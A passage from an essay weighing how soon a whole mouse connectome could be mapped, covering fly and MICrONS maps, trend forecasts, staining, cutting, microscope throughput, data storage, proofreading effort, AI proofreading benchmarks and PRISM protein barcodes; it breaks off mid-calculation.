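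This is a small version of the comparison that Marblestone and Payne want to make between mice and voles. Encouragingly, so few brains were enough to narrow thousands of cell types to a few hundred. But flies are an easy case. Their neurons are so regular that Berg and colleagues could match 97.5 percent of them to cell types in earlier maps. Geneticists also already knew of two genes that mark many of the neurons involved, whereas nobody has an equally convenient marker for pair-bonding in voles.

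### Finished neurons, unfinished synapses

Even the best fly maps leave out many connections. Berg and colleagues proofread essentially every traceable neuron in the male fly, but only 40.1 percent of the synaptic connections the software detected have a proofread neuron at both ends.

Nearly all of the loss is on the receiving side. Proofread neurons account for 94 percent of the output sites but only 42 percent of the receiving sites. Many receiving sites are on thin twigs that the software separated from their parent cells, and there are far too many twigs for people to reattach them all. In the female brain and nerve cord, 18 percent of synapses have identified cells on both sides.

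This does less damage than one might expect. The strengths of connections between matching cell types in the female map agreed closely with those from other flies. If two neurons share 30 synapses, losing more than half of them still leaves an obvious connection, though a connection of only one or two synapses may disappear.

A mouse map of the same standard could therefore trace more than 90 percent of the neurons and still leave most individual synapses unassigned. That would probably be enough to find the main routes through a reward circuit, but it would be a serious problem for an emulation, which is meant to reproduce one particular brain.

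### The zebrafish larva

The zebrafish larva will probably be the first vertebrate with a connectome of its whole brain. That connectome would matter more for alignment than its small size suggests, because fish, unlike flies, have a hypothalamus and brainstem that evolved from the same ancestral structures as ours.

Researchers have finished reconstructing parts of the larva's brainstem and spinal cord, but not its whole brain. In September 2026, four years after the first set of images came out, Google Research still described the proofread version as upcoming, even though the larva has fewer neurons than an adult fly.

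### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

The largest map of mammalian wiring with substantial proofreading comes from MICrONS, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency began funding in 2016. The agency hoped to learn how the cortex computes and to use the results in machine learning.

Researchers recorded the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse ran on a treadmill and watched short video clips, some from *The Matrix*. A team at the Allen Institute then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into about 28,000 slices and imaged them. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) reports that the cutting team worked 12-hour shifts for 12 days straight. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* reports that the whole project took nine years and involved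 more than 150 researchers at 22 institutions.

Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses in the cube. People have carefully traced fewer than 2,000 of the neurons, or under 2 percent. Princeton University described a "major portion" of the diagram as proofread, which overstates the progress if measured by the number of neurons. The other neurons are still usable for some purposes because software often traces the thick parts of a cell correctly, but its tracing of long, thin axons is unreliable.

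The cube of mouse cortex has about as many neurons as a fly brain and about 25 times as much tissue, but its wiring map is much less complete. Nearly every axon in the fly's brain starts and ends inside the map, except those that link the brain to the body. In the cube, many axons come from cells outside it and others lead to targets outside it, and these cells and targets can't be identified from the images. Researchers can trace a signal through the male fly from its eyes to its legs, but they can't yet trace one from the mouse's eyes to its behavior.

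The cube does reveal local wiring rules. For instance, The New York Times reported that the MICrONS researchers identified inhibitory neurons that connect only to certain other types of cell. The cube also showed that the whole procedure works on mammalian tissue at a scale well beyond a fly. Fly maps can't show this because a fly's axons are short and few. A whole mouse connectome needs both the completeness of the fly map and the scale of the mouse map, which nobody has yet combined.

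Princeton University calls the cube about a thousandth of a whole mouse connectome, but judging by both its volume and its neuron count, it is probably closer to one part in 500 or 600. *Large-scale 3D EM connectomics dataset of mouse hippocampal area CA1*, a 2025 preprint, adds images of a region involved in memory. The best human sample, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

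### Two attempts at 10 cubic millimetres

Two American projects are trying to map ten times as much mouse brain as MICrONS did. Both began in September 2023 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health and are due to end in August 2028.

Harvard leads the first, with Google and several other institutions. The project targets the hippocampal formation, which is essential for memory and navigation. Januszewski (2023), in *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain*, gave the planned volume as 10 to 15 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain, and expected about 25 petabytes of data, compared with 1.6 petabytes from MICrONS. Ila Fiete, one of the investigators, told The Transmitter in *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* that the project was meant as a proof of principle for mapping the whole brain.

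The US government cancelled Harvard's grants in 2025, when Harvard and Princeton were still building the microscopes for the mouse connectome project. After a judge ruled against the government, it began notifying Harvard that it would restore many of the grants, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Research Funding Will Resume, Government Signals*. The federal award record, reproduced in HigherGov's *A Center for High-Throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics*, listed the project as ongoing that September. A year later, Google Research still treated the mouse map as future work.

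The Allen Institute leads the second project. It plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres along a loop from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back, a circuit involved in choosing actions. The team also wants to section a whole hemisphere and image it at 120 nanometres (NIH, *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy*, 2024). That is too coarse to show synapses, but the slices survive the imaging, so researchers can re-image any part at higher resolution. In 2026 the Allen Institute still listed the basal ganglia work among its future-looking projects.

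The Allen loop is the more interesting of the two for alignment because the basal ganglia include the striatum, part of which is on Byrnes's list of possible locations for Thought Assessors. Neither project targets the hypothalamus, though, so even complete success would leave most of the steering subsystem unmapped. We would mainly learn whether the methods can work on a whole brain.

When the MICrONS results came out in 2025, Forrest Collman, who heads the Allen project, said in a CNN story carried by KION that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible. He hoped to be able to say otherwise in three or four years. That would be 2028 or 2029, and the mapping itself would still have to be done.

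### What the trend line predicts

The simplest way to forecast M, the date of the first whole mammalian connectome, is to extend the past growth in the number of neurons mapped. If the count rises from N₁ to N₂ in t years, its doubling time is

d = t / log₂(N₂ / N₁).

Connectomes grew from the worm's 302 neurons in 1986 to the fly's 139,255 in 2024. That is 8.85 doublings in 38 years, or one every 4.3 years. Reaching the mouse's 70 million neurons would take another 8.97 doublings. At the same pace, that would take 38.5 years, and the mouse connectome would arrive in about 2062.

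The arithmetic is right, but the forecast has little support. A fly has about 460 times as many neurons as a worm, and a mouse has about 500 times as many as a fly. The forecast in effect assumes that going from fly to mouse will take as long as going from worm to fly.

Other pairs of maps give very different answers:

| Maps used | Doubling time | Count reaches 70 million |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) to female fly brain (2024) | 4.3 years | about 2062 |
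| Fly half-brain (2020) to female fly brain (2024) | 1.6 years | about 2038 |
| Fly half-brain (2020) to male fly (2026) | 2.2 years | about 2045 |
| Female fly brain (2024) to male fly (2026) | 7.7 years | about 2093 |

The trend in the last row is unreliable, since the male map has more neurons than the female one mostly because it includes the nerve cord. The fast trend in the second row has a similar flaw. Researchers had already imaged the whole female brain when the half-brain map came out in 2020, so much of the growth over the next four years came from finishing the map of that brain. Assuming that the same growth will continue for another nine doublings would be risky.

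Fitting a curve to all of the points would not help much either. Each species has a roughly fixed number of neurons, so once researchers have finished the fly, the count can't rise much until they finish a bigger brain. Of the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues cover, the mouse is the next largest. The record will probably stay near 170,000 neurons for years and then jump, unless somebody completes an animal of intermediate size first. There was a similar long gap after 1986, which an average growth rate doesn't show.

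Neuron count may also be the wrong measure, since a mouse brain has much more tissue per neuron than a fly brain. Abbott and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain has ten million times the volume of a worm's. That implies a fly brain has 800 to 950 times the volume of a worm's, and a mouse brain has 10,500 to 12,500 times the volume of a fly's. Repeating the calculation with volume moves the forecast from the early 2060s to the late 2070s.

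Another estimate uses only mammals. The MICrONS team first put its cubic millimetre online in 2021. If the two current projects deliver 10 cubic millimetres in 2028, that will be a tenfold increase in seven years. At that rate, reaching 500 cubic millimetres, a further factor of 50, would take about 12 more years, until 2040. Counting from 2025, when the MICrONS papers appeared, gives a faster rate and a date of 2033. Neither estimate includes time for proofreading.

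This version is also only a line through two points, one of which hasn't happened yet, but readers can update it soon. Counting from 2021, each year that the 10-cubic-millimetre maps slip past 2028 delays the whole-brain date by about 2.7 years.

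## Imaging a whole mouse brain

In early 2026, the largest brain volumes imaged at synaptic resolution were about one cubic millimetre, according to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*. A mouse brain is about 500 times that size. More microscopes would close much of the gap, because they can image different parts of one brain at the same time. But the tissue first has to survive staining and cutting, and both get harder as the sample gets bigger.

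### Preserving and staining the tissue

Researchers first anaesthetise the mouse and pump aldehydes, chemicals that lock proteins in place, through its heart. The blood vessels carry the aldehydes to every part of the brain within minutes, so this step works nearly as well for a whole brain as for a small piece.

Staining is harder. Cell membranes barely show up under an electron microscope until researchers coat them with heavy metals, mainly osmium, which has to soak in from the outside. Established recipes worked on samples up to about a millimetre thick, but a mouse brain is 5 to 10 millimetres across. In 2022, *In situ X-ray-assisted electron microscopy staining for large biological samples* still described the lack of a reliable recipe for thicker samples as an obstacle.

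Song, Feng and Helmstaedter (2023), in *High-contrast en bloc staining of mouse whole-brain and human brain samples*, largely solved the problem of staining a whole mouse brain to its centre without damaging the outside. They first tried soaking the tissue in osmium for three to six days. The stain reached the centre, but by then the outer layer, the cortex, had begun to fall apart, and many of its cells looked as though their contents had leaked out. The damage was visible under an electron microscope but not in X-ray scans of the same samples. Chilling the osmium to 4°C prevented the damage.

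The large samples also cracked, usually when soaked in water at a later step. An extra osmium treatment beforehand made them strong enough to withstand up to 100 hours of soaking. The last problem was the resin, a liquid plastic that hardens inside the tissue and supports it during cutting. It tended to thicken before it reached the middle of the sample, so Song and colleagues kept it cold and thinned it with a little acetone.

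They stained four half-brains and two whole brains this way. To check the quality, they imaged a block from the centre of one half-brain and traced 20 randomly chosen axons. Their error rate was about the same as in a small sample stained by the older method.

Some defects remain. The walls of larger blood vessels pull away from the surrounding tissue, the cerebellum needs special care, and tiny cracks occasionally appear in deep regions with many myelinated fibres (axons wrapped in a fatty insulating layer). The cracks are a particular concern for alignment because the brainstem, which contains much of Byrnes's steering subsystem, has many of these fibres.

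### Cutting it without losing slices

There are two main ways to cut the block. In block-face imaging, the microscope images the top surface, a knife or ion beam inside the machine removes a very thin layer, and the cycle repeats. Successive images line up well, but cutting destroys each layer, so it can't be imaged again. The other method collects every slice on a long tape. Several microscopes can then share the slices and image any of them again, but slices wrinkle, tear and go missing. According to *Progress Towards Mammalian Whole-Brain Cellular Connectomics*, a 2016 review, the main challenge in imaging a whole brain with the block-face method is building a precise enough cutter, while with the tape method it is reliably collecting intact slices.

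Speed isn't the main worry. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) calculate that one tape-collecting machine, cutting 4,000 one-square-millimetre slices a day, would take 8.56 years to cut a mouse brain. With a wider blade that cuts slices three millimetres on a side, it would take less than a year, and a project could run several machines.

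Reliability is harder to achieve. Even with the wider blade, a mouse brain would require about 1.4 million slices at the usual thickness of 40 nanometres, compared with 28,000 for the MICrONS cube. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres across, so losing a few neighbouring slices may make it impossible to match axons across the gap. Song and colleagues cut two series of undamaged slices from the centre of a stained whole brain, but they had first trimmed the block to about 4 by 2 millimetres.

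A newer approach avoids most of the thin cuts by starting with slices up to 10 micrometres thick, which are much easier to handle. Researchers then shave each slice down with a broad ion beam, imaging it after every pass. At 10 micrometres, the same wide blade would cut a mouse brain into fewer than 6,000 slices.

### Electron microscopes

An ordinary scanning electron microscope sweeps one beam across the tissue and records one pixel at a time. A multi-beam microscope does the same with 61 or 91 beams at once. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* describes a 61-beam machine whose beams are 12 micrometres apart. Each beam scans its own small patch, and software joins the patches into one image about 100 micrometres wide.

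These machines sustain much lower speeds than advertised. Zanichelli and colleagues give a peak of 3.6 billion voxels a second for a 91-beam microscope, but an effective rate of only 100 to 200 million after allowing for downtime and sample changes. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* gives a peak of 1.8 billion on brain tissue, and an effective rate of 190 million for a 61-beam machine that imaged a large dataset.

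Most of the difference comes from how long each beam spends on a pixel. The 1.8 billion figure assumes 50 nanoseconds, but the 61-beam machine spent 200, which gives a cleaner image. At that pace it could record at most 305 million pixels a second, and its actual rate implies that it was scanning about 62 percent of the time. Moving the sample, refocusing and maintenance took up the rest. Eliminating that idle time would make such a machine only about 1.6 times faster. Larger gains would require more beams or less time per pixel, which would need software that can trace neurons in noisier images.

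Transmission electron microscopes are a cheaper option. They send electrons through a thin slice, and a camera captures a whole tile of the image at once. Normally the microscope then has to move the slice and wait for it to stop shaking. A team at Princeton adapted old microscopes to steer the beam across nine tiles between moves. Each adapted microscope cost about $500,000, compared with about $4 million for a 61-beam machine. The team projects that four of them, running 65 percent of the time, could image a cubic millimetre in 37 days. That is about 134 million voxels a second each, roughly the speed of a multi-beam microscope.

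### How long a mouse brain would take

The time needed to image a brain is

T = V / (v × r × n),

where V is the volume of the brain, v is the volume of one voxel, r is the number of voxels that one machine records per second, averaged over the whole year, and n is the number of machines. Without n, the formula gives the total work in machine-years, the work that one microscope does in a year.

A brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels measuring 10 nanometres on a side, or 10¹⁵ per cubic millimetre. At an effective rate of 150 million voxels a second, imaging it would take one machine about 106 years, or 21 machines about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues make the same calculation with a rate of 200 million and get about four years for 20 machines. Peak rates can mislead, since the peak of 3.6 billion voxels a second would suggest that a single microscope could finish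 in less than four and a half years.

Elsewhere in their report, however, Zanichelli and colleagues say that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes. They scale up from the Allen Institute's five-year, 10-cubic-millimetre project, which has two 91-beam microscopes. A mouse brain is 42 to 50 times larger, which would strictly require 84 to 100 microscopes, so their figure makes sense only if the project's two are busy about half the time. Even that probably overstates the imaging time. At 150 million voxels a second, two microscopes would finish 10 cubic millimetres in about 13 months, and much of a pilot project's time goes on building and testing equipment.

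Still, 40 to 50 machines is a sensible number to plan for. Each would have to image between 63 and 79 million voxels a second. That seems realistic, because a 61-beam microscope averaged 67 million voxels a second over the 326 days it took to image the best human sample, a cubic millimetre.

The table shows how many machine-years a mouse brain would take at different voxel sizes and effective rates.

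| Voxel size (nm) | Voxels in the brain | At 200 million a second | At 150 million | At 67 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 × 40 | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ | 124 | 165 | 370 |
| 10 × 10 × 10 | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 79 | 106 | 236 |
| 18 × 18 × 18 | 0.86 × 10¹⁷ | 14 | 18 | 41 |
| 20 × 20 × 20 | 0.63 × 10¹⁷ | 10 | 13 | 30 |

Voxel size matters most, because doubling the length of each side cuts the number of voxels to image by a factor of eight. Collins and colleagues assume that tracing could work with cubic voxels up to about 18 nanometres on a side if the staining and contrast are good. But using large voxels to save microscope time might make tracing harder, because software and people would have to follow thin axons through blurrier images.

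Downtime has a smaller effect. Collins and colleagues estimate that imaging would take about 140 machine-years on the Princeton microscopes, apparently assuming the machines run continuously. At the 65 percent uptime the Princeton team assumed, it would take about 200 machine-years, so a five-year project would need around 40 microscopes.

These numbers are within reach of a large scientific project, but few laboratories have even one such machine. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres worldwide would ever image a whole mouse brain. Access may be improving. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes plans by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, to make high-throughput imaging available across biology.

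### Expansion microscopy

Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes and can show which proteins are present, but they can't normally distinguish objects closer together than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak it in chemicals that form a gel, anchor its proteins to the gel, soften the tissue and add water. The gel swells and pulls everything apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, two structures that were 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart.

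The best demonstration so far is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). It expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold, stained all the proteins in the tissue, and traced its neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy projects. It also labelled proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes usually miss. This is an advantage in the reward circuits, where molecular labels are close to essential.

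But LICONN is slow. Its standard confocal microscope took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is half a million times larger, so imaging it would take 3.25 million hours, or about 370 years on one microscope. Finishing in five years would take 74 microscopes running without downtime.

The obvious remedy is a light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin plane of tissue and photographs all of it at once. Collins and colleagues estimate how long it would take to image a mouse brain by combining existing light-sheet microscopes and expansion methods. Two of the combinations, both with 24-fold expansion, would need 155 and 227 machine-years. A third would need only 4.7. It relies on a gel that dissolves under ultraviolet light, so the microscope can image the top layer, remove it and continue downward. In the original experiment, researchers imaged a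 mouse's olfactory bulb in ten days, but they had expanded the tissue only twofold and couldn't reconstruct some of the dendrites and synapses. The 4.7 figure assumes that 4.5-fold expansion would solve this, and that the microscope would stay as fast even though the extra expansion dilutes the fluorescent stain.

A microscope described in March 2026 makes such estimates more believable. *pan-ASLM* reports a light-sheet microscope built for tissue expanded about 20-fold, with an effective resolution of 25 nanometres. It takes minutes to image samples that take a confocal microscope hours. Its 10-megapixel camera can take up to 20 pictures a second, or about 200 million pixels a second. If it could sustain that rate with voxels 12.5 nanometres wide, half the resolution distance, one microscope would take about 40 years to image a mouse brain. This figure is calculated from the microscope's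 specifications, and nobody has used the microscope on anything close to a whole brain.

ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope from the Allen Institute, already images whole mouse brains, taking 24 hours per colour for a brain expanded threefold. At its rate of 946 million voxels a second, imaging a brain at 10 nanometres would take about 17 machine-years, but its optics are too coarse for that resolution. With fourfold expansion it resolves about 250 nanometres, and Collins and colleagues calculate that even 24-fold expansion would leave voxels of about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres. The Allen team has used the microscope to make projection maps, not connectomes. A new lens should bring the resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse for dense tracing.

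*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) makes one of the more optimistic claims in the field, that light-sheet and expansion microscopy can match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. It cites ExA-SPIM as support. ExA-SPIM has the speed and LICONN has the resolution, but nobody has yet shown both in one system on a large piece of tissue.

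Expansion also makes the brain awkward to handle. A mouse brain, about half a millilitre in volume, would fill two litres if expanded 16-fold in every direction, and almost seven at 24-fold. Researchers therefore have to cut it up, and Collins and colleagues found no reliable way to do this before or after expansion. Embedding the tissue in ordinary resin to cut it beforehand would stop it from swelling, and the swollen gel is too elastic to cut cleanly. Many expansion protocols start with slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A brain 10 millimetres long would make 140 to 200 of these, and software would have to match the axons at every boundary. Protein barcodes could help, but reading them takes several rounds of staining and imaging, and each round adds to the machine-years.

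### X-ray imaging

X-rays can pass through a whole block of tissue, so researchers can rotate the block in the beam and compute its interior from the images instead of cutting thousands of thin slices. The block is usually intact afterwards. Researchers can also X-ray tissue prepared for electron microscopy, as *Experimental comparison of X-ray ptychographic and holographic nanotomography of metal-stained neuronal tissue* did with mouse brain in 2025. Progress in staining whole brains should help both X-ray imaging and electron microscopy.

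The obstacle for X-ray imaging is resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has resolved single synapses, at better than 40 nanometres, but only in frozen samples embedded in a special radiation-resistant resin. Images of larger volumes have been coarser, and those of whole brains have been only sharp enough to show cells. Sharper images need a higher dose of radiation, which damages the tissue. The work also requires very bright X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator on which scientists from many fields compete for time.

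Expanding the tissue first might avoid the dose problem, because the X-rays wouldn't have to resolve such small structures. In *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, Collins (2026) presents what he believes are the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. They show cell bodies but no axons or dendrites, because the stain also stuck to a lot of other material. He used a laboratory X-ray source and says the method will need changes before it works at a synchrotron. X-ray imaging could eventually be the fastest method, but a project starting in the next few years couldn't rely on it.

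### An exabyte of images

At two bytes per voxel, 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels take up 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte (a million terabytes). Abbott and colleagues arrived at the same figure in 2020.

Estimates of the storage cost differ by a factor of a thousand. Collins and colleagues put it at $942,700, but they assume 18-nanometre voxels and one byte per voxel, which gives only 86 petabytes (86,000 terabytes). At their price of $11 per terabyte, hard disks for an exabyte would cost $11 million. Payne says keeping one mouse's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Cloud companies charge for as long as they store the data, and their prices also cover electricity, staff and spare copies. A project that bought its own disks would have to pay for those separately, so its total cost would be somewhere between the disk price and the cloud price.

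Compression could make the question much less important. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a neural network that shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. That would reduce an exabyte to about 8 petabytes, which would fit on less than $100,000 worth of disks. But the network discards some detail, and nobody yet knows which details will matter. Zanichelli and colleagues think that early whole-brain projects should keep enough detail to show structures such as synaptic vesicles, the tiny packets in which neurons store neurotransmitter. Software that infers a neuron's neurotransmitter from its appearance might need them.

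To avoid storing the full exabyte even briefly, the project would have to compress the images as they came off the microscopes. A five-year scan would produce about 550 terabytes a day, which is demanding, but the European weather forecasting centre already generates 400. Processing the images immediately would also let operators retake a blurred image while the slice is still in the machine. In block-face imaging, they have to notice the blur before the next cut.

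### The same calculation for a human brain

A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres. At 150 million voxels a second, imaging it would take about 250,000 machine-years, so finishing in ten years would require 25,000 microscopes. Mineault and colleagues estimate 50,000, which implies an effective rate of about 76 million voxels a second, close to what the 61-beam machine achieved on the human sample. Even the fastest combination that Collins and colleagues considered, the dissolving gel with 4.5-fold expansion, would need more than 11,000 machine-years. The raw images would fill about 2,400 exabytes, or around 15 percent of all the digital storage in the world in 2025, although 128-fold compression would reduce that to 19 exabytes. Staining the tissue would become a problem long before storing the data, since the largest piece of human brain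 that Song and colleagues stained was 12 cubic millimetres, a hundred-thousandth of the whole.

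## Tracing the neurons and correcting errors

Tracing software is usually right at any one spot, but an axon passes through so many spots that even rare errors add up. Estimates of the proofreading needed for a mouse brain range from a few thousand to several hundred thousand person-years.

### How segmentation goes wrong

In a common method of segmentation, a neural network trained on neurons that people have traced scores how likely each pair of nearby voxels is to lie inside the same cell. A membrane between the two voxels lowers the score. Another program groups voxels from high-scoring pairs into fragments and joins the fragments into neurons.

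Splits often happen where slices are missing, according to *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can proofread. Merges tend to happen where the membrane between two cells is too faint to see.

Suppose the software has a probability p of making an error each time it follows an axon from one slice to the next. If the errors are independent, the chance of following the axon through n slices without any error is

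(1 − p)ⁿ.

With slices 40 nanometres thick, an axon that runs straight through the stack crosses 25,000 of them per millimetre.

| Error rate per slice | Over 0.1 mm | Over 1 mm | Over 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 78% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 98% | 78% |

Software that is right 99.99 percent of the time would therefore trace about one axon in twelve correctly over a single millimetre. To have an even chance of tracing an axon correctly over 10 millimetres, it could make at most one error in about 360,000 slices.

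Real errors cluster in damaged slices and in the thinnest stretches of axon rather than occurring independently, so some axons are traced without errors while others have repeated breaks in their tracing. Axons also branch, and each branch adds to n.

### How much work proofreading takes

Proofreading FlyWire's 139,255 neurons took 33 person-years. That is about 28 minutes per neuron if a person-year is 2,000 hours of work, or 19 minutes if it is about 1,340 hours spent proofreading. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of corrections at about three million, or 22 per neuron.

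In the MICrONS mouse dataset, people spent years making over a million manual fixes to trace about 1,500 neurons, according to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly 670 fixes per neuron, 30 times as many as in the fly.

The tissue is a likelier explanation than the software. Mouse axons are longer and more complicated, and the MICrONS team lost enough slices that it had to divide the cube into pieces and reconstruct them separately. Worse software is probably not the reason, because the same computing team segmented both the FlyWire brain and the MICrONS cube under Thomas Macrina, who runs the brain-mapping company Zetta AI, according to Foresight Institute's *AI for whole brain circuit mapping*.

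At FlyWire's effort per neuron, correcting the errors in a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would take about 16,600 person-years. At MICrONS's rate of fixes per neuron, it would take 47 billion fixes, or about 510,000 person-years if each took as long as a fix in FlyWire.

The fly figure is almost certainly too low for most of the mouse brain, but the MICrONS figure is biased high because its proofreaders worked on cortical neurons, which are large. About 60 percent of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, tiny neurons with a few short dendrites. If each granule cell took as much work as a fly neuron, and every other neuron took as much as one in MICrONS, the total would be about 215,000 person-years.

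Even that mixture is only a rough guide. Granule cells have very thin, densely bundled axons, so they may be harder to trace than their size suggests. The edges of the MICrONS cube also cut off many axons, so complete neurons would have needed more corrections. Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years falls between the extremes, but all of these numbers are based on software that is now several years old.

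### Better software

Google's current system, PATHFINDER, first identifies fragments of neurons, then searches for ways to join them and checks whether the resulting shapes resemble real neurons. In a test on axons in mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. Its developers calculate that proofreading a whole mouse brain could be up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed.

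*AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (2026) describes the latest improvement to PATHFINDER, which is to train it partly on artificial pieces of neuron generated by a second model, MoGen. Januszewski and Rieger trained MoGen on 1,795 axons that people had checked, and experts could not tell its output from real fragments. When artificial shapes made up 10 percent of PATHFINDER's training data, PATHFINDER made 4.4 percent fewer errors on mouse axons held back for testing, mostly because it made fewer merges. They say this small improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain, which shows how much work Google thinks is left.

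If 157 person-years is 4.4 percent of the work, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years, or 720 people working for five years. That is a large workforce but not an impossible one. Multiplying 3,600 by 84 gives about 300,000 person-years, so the earlier estimates behind Google's comparison were probably in the same range as the calculations above.

| Basis of the estimate | Person-years for a mouse brain |
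|---|---|
| PATHFINDER in 2026, implied by Januszewski and Rieger | 3,600 |
| FlyWire's effort per neuron | 16,600 |
| Wellcome | 100,000 |
| Granule cells at the fly rate, other neurons at the MICrONS rate | 215,000 |
| MICrONS fixes per neuron | 510,000 |

The lowest figure is the most relevant to a project starting now, but it is an extrapolation from a small piece of cortex. It depends on the software doing equally well in the brainstem and everywhere else, and on staining and cutting a whole brain producing images as clean as a small sample's. A damaged region could easily cancel the savings.

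Software can also do some of the proofreading, for instance by checking traced objects against rules about what a neuron should look like. Under one such rule, an object with two cell bodies must contain a merge error. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a tool that works partly by such rules, but says that large connectomes still need proofreading after segmentation.

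The other approach is to learn from past corrections. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, released 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders, covering mouse, fly, human and zebrafish tissue. Li and colleagues used them to test AI models that accept both images and text. Each question showed several electron microscope views of one place, with the relevant fragments tinted. The task was to determine whether two fragments belonged to the same neuron, for a possible split, or whether one fragment belonged to a single neuron, for a possible merge. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

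After training on the experts' decisions, the best model scored 95 percent on splits and 91 percent on merges, about the same as a smaller network built for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, general-purpose models given at most four examples, scored between 57 and 76 percent. Specialised training clearly helps, though newer general-purpose models may do better.

Models trained only on mouse and fly tissue also performed fairly well on species that were not in their training data. The best scores were 83 percent on splits and 77 percent on merges in human tissue, and 88 percent on splits and 83 percent on merges in zebrafish. This matters for Marblestone and Payne's plan, because nobody has a large set of corrected vole or mole-rat neurons to train on.

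When errors are rare, most of the alarms from a model with 91 percent accuracy can be false. Suppose a model checks 10,000 places, of which 100 contain a merge, and is right 91 percent of the time whether or not a merge is present. It will find 91 of the merges but also raise 891 false alarms, so about nine out of ten alarms will be wrong. Letting it cut neurons apart on its own would do more harm than good. It would still help human proofreaders, who would have 982 places to check instead of 10,000.

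*Autoproof* (2025) describes a model that learned from the proofreaders of the male fly's nervous system. It could have achieved 90 percent of the benefit of one proofreading workflow at 80 percent less cost. The developers also let it attach 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which would have taken a person about four years. That raised the completeness of the fly's connections by only 1.3 percentage points, because so many fragments remain unattached.

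### Giving each neuron a barcode

Better software still has to infer a neuron's identity from its shape. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, labels each neuron with a barcode, a combination of proteins that should be the same all along the neuron and different in its neighbours. If an axon disappears into a damaged region, software can look for the same combination on the other side.

Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, tested PRISM in the hippocampus of a mouse:

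1. They made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, each with a different short tag, and put the gene for each version into a harmless virus. They injected a mixture of the viruses into the hippocampus. Each neuron took up a random selection and made the corresponding proteins, which spread through its dendrites and axon.
2. At least three weeks later, they removed the brain, cut it into slices 50 micrometres thick and expanded the tissue fivefold in a gel. This gave voxels of about 35 by 35 by 80 nanometres.
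3. They stained a few of the tags with antibodies, photographed them, removed the antibodies with heat and detergent, and stained the next few. After 12 rounds of imaging they had pictures of all 18 tags and of five proteins found at synapses.
4. Software aligned the rounds and smoothed out the signal within each neuron. It then segmented the tissue using both shape and barcode, and joined two voxels only when both kinds of evidence supported it. This produced few merges but many splits.
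5. To repair the splits, the software calculated an average barcode for each fragment and joined nearby fragments whose barcodes matched.

The imaged region was about 0.01 cubic millimetres, or one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Park and colleagues measured how far they could follow a neuron, on average, before reaching an error. Using barcodes in segmentation (step 4) increased this distance about fourfold, and repairing splits (step 5) brought the total increase to about eightfold.

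The eightfold figure compares PRISM with tracing the same neurons from a single fluorescent colour, not with PATHFINDER or any other electron microscopy system. Using barcodes in segmentation roughly halved the number of corrections needed, from 1,466 to 690, so following a neuron eight times as far does not mean one-eighth of the proofreading.

In the small region where Park and colleagues tested the repair step separately, their measure of split errors fell by 60 percent. Their measure of merge errors nearly tripled from a low starting point, because the software joined some neighbouring neurons that had similar barcodes. Overall accuracy still improved, and it improved more when the software used more tags.

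### Why position still matters

Each tag is either present or absent, so 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, including the one with no tags at all. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so even if every combination were equally common,

70,000,000 / 262,144 ≈ 267

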